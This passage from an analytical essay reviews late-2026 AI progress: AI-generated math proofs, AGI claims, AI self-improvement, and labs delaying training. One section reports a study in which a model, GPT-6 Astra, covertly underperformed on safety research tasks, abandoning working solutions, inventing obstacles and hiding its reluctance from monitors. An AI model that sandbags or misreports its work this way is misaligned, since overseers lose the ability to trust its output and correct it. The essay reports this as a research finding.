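OpenAI's model also made progress on problems other than Navier–Stokes. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems. It made progress on 372 of them, or roughly one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried.

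The new results were also far cheaper. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average computing at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated would cost between $100 and $1,000. The Navier–Stokes run had used about 10,000 agents and cost several million dollars. If failures cost as much as successes, 4,000 attempts would cost $4 million even at $1,000 each, so OpenAI may have spent about as much on hundreds of new results as it had on the Navier–Stokes run.

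Both of the summer's headline results were counterexamples, but Leech and colleagues found only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. One of the other results was a 199-page proof.

That proof was about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter here all lie in a vertical strip, with real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that they all lie exactly on the strip's centre line. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains the hypothesis for general readers. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from slivers along the strip's edges, which narrow higher up the strip. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a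 quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

Zeros far from the centre line would mean large errors in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number x. The October result limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, those limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹². OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably cost much more than the average.

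Some of the papers depend on others in the collection, so an error in one can invalidate several. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers and a construction that the other two used. One of the most celebrated papers, on whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two others in the collection.

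OpenAI waited for a complete Lean check before announcing its proof in September, but in October it published its papers without waiting for one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard wrote that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and that nobody had yet systematically tested what the code proved. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted from Buzzard's post, the code does not state the paper's main theorem in about 38 of 290 cases. For Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, which is weak evidence in favour of the checks. OpenAI also repaired 14 other papers, and Leech and colleagues considered this normal for frontier research.

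### The proofs of November

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced their unforced Navier–Stokes result, and Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought the Navier–Stokes result would have been huge news on any other day. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written by hand.

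*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. An expert himself, he had spent months guiding Claude, so his proof is evidence of what a specialist and a model can do together. OpenAI's single prompts are better evidence of what a model can do by itself.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that his theorem matched the vetted statement exactly. Several independent programs checked the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. This was sensible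 because Lean had recently had a bug that could in principle have let a false proof through. By contrast, a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared the same day, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question of whether VP equals VNP dates from the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the Millennium Prize problem of whether every puzzle with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve.

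VP ≠ VNP comes down to two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. To find the permanent, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them together, does this in every possible way and adds up the products. The determinant is calculated the same way, except that half of the products get a minus sign. A 30-by-30 table has about 2.7 × 10³² products, but the minus signs make a shortcut possible, and a computer can find the determinant in tens of thousands of steps. The new proofs show that no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the field, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

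On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast method for another problem that had been open for decades, finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They used GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in the month, so research of this kind no longer required a model that only one company could use.

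A Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems (2026) listed P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem as still open in late November.

### Understanding and careers

Tao's fear that proofs would arrive without understanding looked better founded after October. Markianos (2026) reported on the problem under the headline *AI is solving math problems faster than humans can understand the solutions*. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, but expected some uses to follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all of them. He took this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the work. Mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*), and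 the company promised to fund workshops and conferences on the major results.

Younger mathematicians were already pessimistic. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, so the 722 papers cannot explain the result. The survey measured expectations rather than departures, and the cuts in American research funding that worried Mathew in July may explain some of the pessimism.

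### From mathematics to AGI

The autumn's mathematical results were a better argument for AGI than anything Brockman or Huang had offered. Research mathematics requires long chains of reasoning, good choices between approaches and new ideas, and a model could now do all of this in most areas of the subject. Other intellectual work draws on the same abilities. The argument is that the same model should therefore be able to do most of that work too, now or soon. The economist Gans (2026) came close to this conclusion in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*, the day after the October release. He expected nearly every knowledge worker to face the same disruption over the next year or so.

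In September the argument did not apply to Astra, the model Brockman had been talking about. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal model solved, at best, nearly 48% of a selected set of open problems, almost three times Astra's best. By late November a released model was producing new research too, but it was Astra's successor, released two months after the September claims, so its success cannot show that AGI had already arrived when they were made.

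Cost was another good objection in September, since few employers would pay millions of dollars for one piece of work. The objection became much weaker when OpenAI reported that each result took an average of three hours of computing.

The objection that mathematics is unusually easy to check has held up better. Solving 6% of a list of open problems is a major success because checking can separate the good proofs from the bad, and failed attempts do little harm. Most work has no such check. A law firm whose AI model gave sound advice 6% of the time would have to work out which advice was sound, and might as well have done the work itself. The comparison is a little unfair, because ordinary legal questions are much easier than problems that have defeated every expert. Still, a proof about fluids can't show that a model is reliable on ordinary questions, so someone has to show that separately.

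Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had published too little about its methods and failures for anyone to tell. The company disclosed how many problems it had tried, but it released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Marcus's second possibility is hard to reconcile with the range of the mathematics. His complaint about transfer to other fields is fair, because nothing in the 722 papers tests such transfer.

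### Later evidence on Astra and its successor

In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Its predecessor had already scored 99.9% with that kind of setup, so scores on the standard setup are a better measure of progress. The new model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, up from 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Neither model solved all the games with the standard setup, which ARC Prize expects a future AGI to do.

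On 4 November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure this, researchers gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

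Because the tasks were matched, a lack of skill is a poor explanation for the drop, which coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI conceded that for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, an open refusal would arguably have been right. The problem was that Astra hid its reluctance, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

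At the launch, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, citing a test based on the Hugging Face breach. In that test, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This result is compatible with the November study, because the launch test measured whether a model did more than its users allowed, while the study found one secretly doing less than they asked. The November finding weakens the case for calling Astra "highly autonomous" in the Charter's sense, since users can't safely leave it unsupervised if it may secretly hold back. It is a bigger problem for the plan Marks described in September, in which AI systems would do much of the work of aligning their successors.

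The economy also had not changed as it would if machines outperformed people at most paid work. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. These effects came from spending on AI, not from work done by AI. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

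Such figures are a weak test of Astra, which came out less than four weeks before the end of the third quarter. Companies also need time to reorganise their work around a new tool. But Brockman and Huang had spoken of AGI as already here, and the Charter's definition of AGI is almost entirely about economic effect.

Neither man appears to have withdrawn or revised the claim by early December. Huang resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct, and Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November, less than two weeks later. The deadline for Altman's forecast of an internal system that one could call AGI was still a few weeks away.

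### Whether AI had begun to improve itself

Coxon's warning depended on AI soon taking over the work of improving AI. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

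Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed since October, or he may have been using the term loosely, for any help that AI gives in building its successors. The laboratory already had plenty of that help in October, and had denied only that the help made progress much faster. The October report is the better evidence for the period it covers, because it was supported by an index.

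On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This makes the chip count in Huang's post seem even weaker evidence of AGI.

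Kaplan's point both supports and weakens Coxon's argument. If progress comes mainly from ideas, AI systems that have good ideas could speed it up without waiting for new data centres. But researchers have to test ideas by training models, and Kaplan still described computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account of where the gains came from also doesn't show whether people or machines had the ideas behind them.

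Choosing which idea to test may be the harder part to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of plans for safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports that two models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. GPT-6.2 Astra also supplied the main ideas for the new network algorithm that month.

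The test was small, with only 92 pairs, and experts' preferences are not always right, but the result fits Pachocki's observation that AI improves faster at what is easy to measure. By early December AI was clearly doing a large share of the work inside these companies, but there was no good public evidence that AI progress was accelerating itself in the way Coxon feared. His own date, the end of 2027, was still more than a year away.

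### Whether the companies slowed down

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Of these measures, the 14-day wait is aimed most directly at self-improvement, because it briefly keeps each model from helping to build the next.

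The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect may be this small because Anthropic's other research continues and its rivals keep training. The estimate does not account for what Anthropic does with the time. If the company used it to fix a weakness that would otherwise have let a model escape, the benefit would be greater than the estimate suggests.

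OpenAI's record is harder to judge. It had paused training in September, and on the 28th Markianos and Lindsey Choo reported for Platformer that it had cancelled a new model over safety fears. The cancelled model was probably not the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof, because OpenAI said on 6 October that it was working to release that one responsibly. It was unclear in early December whether the company had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, may be the model behind the proof, a descendant of it or something separate.

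Releases did not slow. After Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, then GPT-6.1 Sol, then the two GPT-6.2 models. Google DeepMind, whose co-founder Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's September essay, released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Release frequency is imperfect evidence of the pace of research, since a company can release models often while training more cautiously, but it shows little sign of restraint.

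Anthropic's delay is evidence against the strongest version of Coxon's argument, that competition stops any company from holding back alone. But Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models in mid-November, and a leading company can accept a six-week delay more easily than one trying to catch up.
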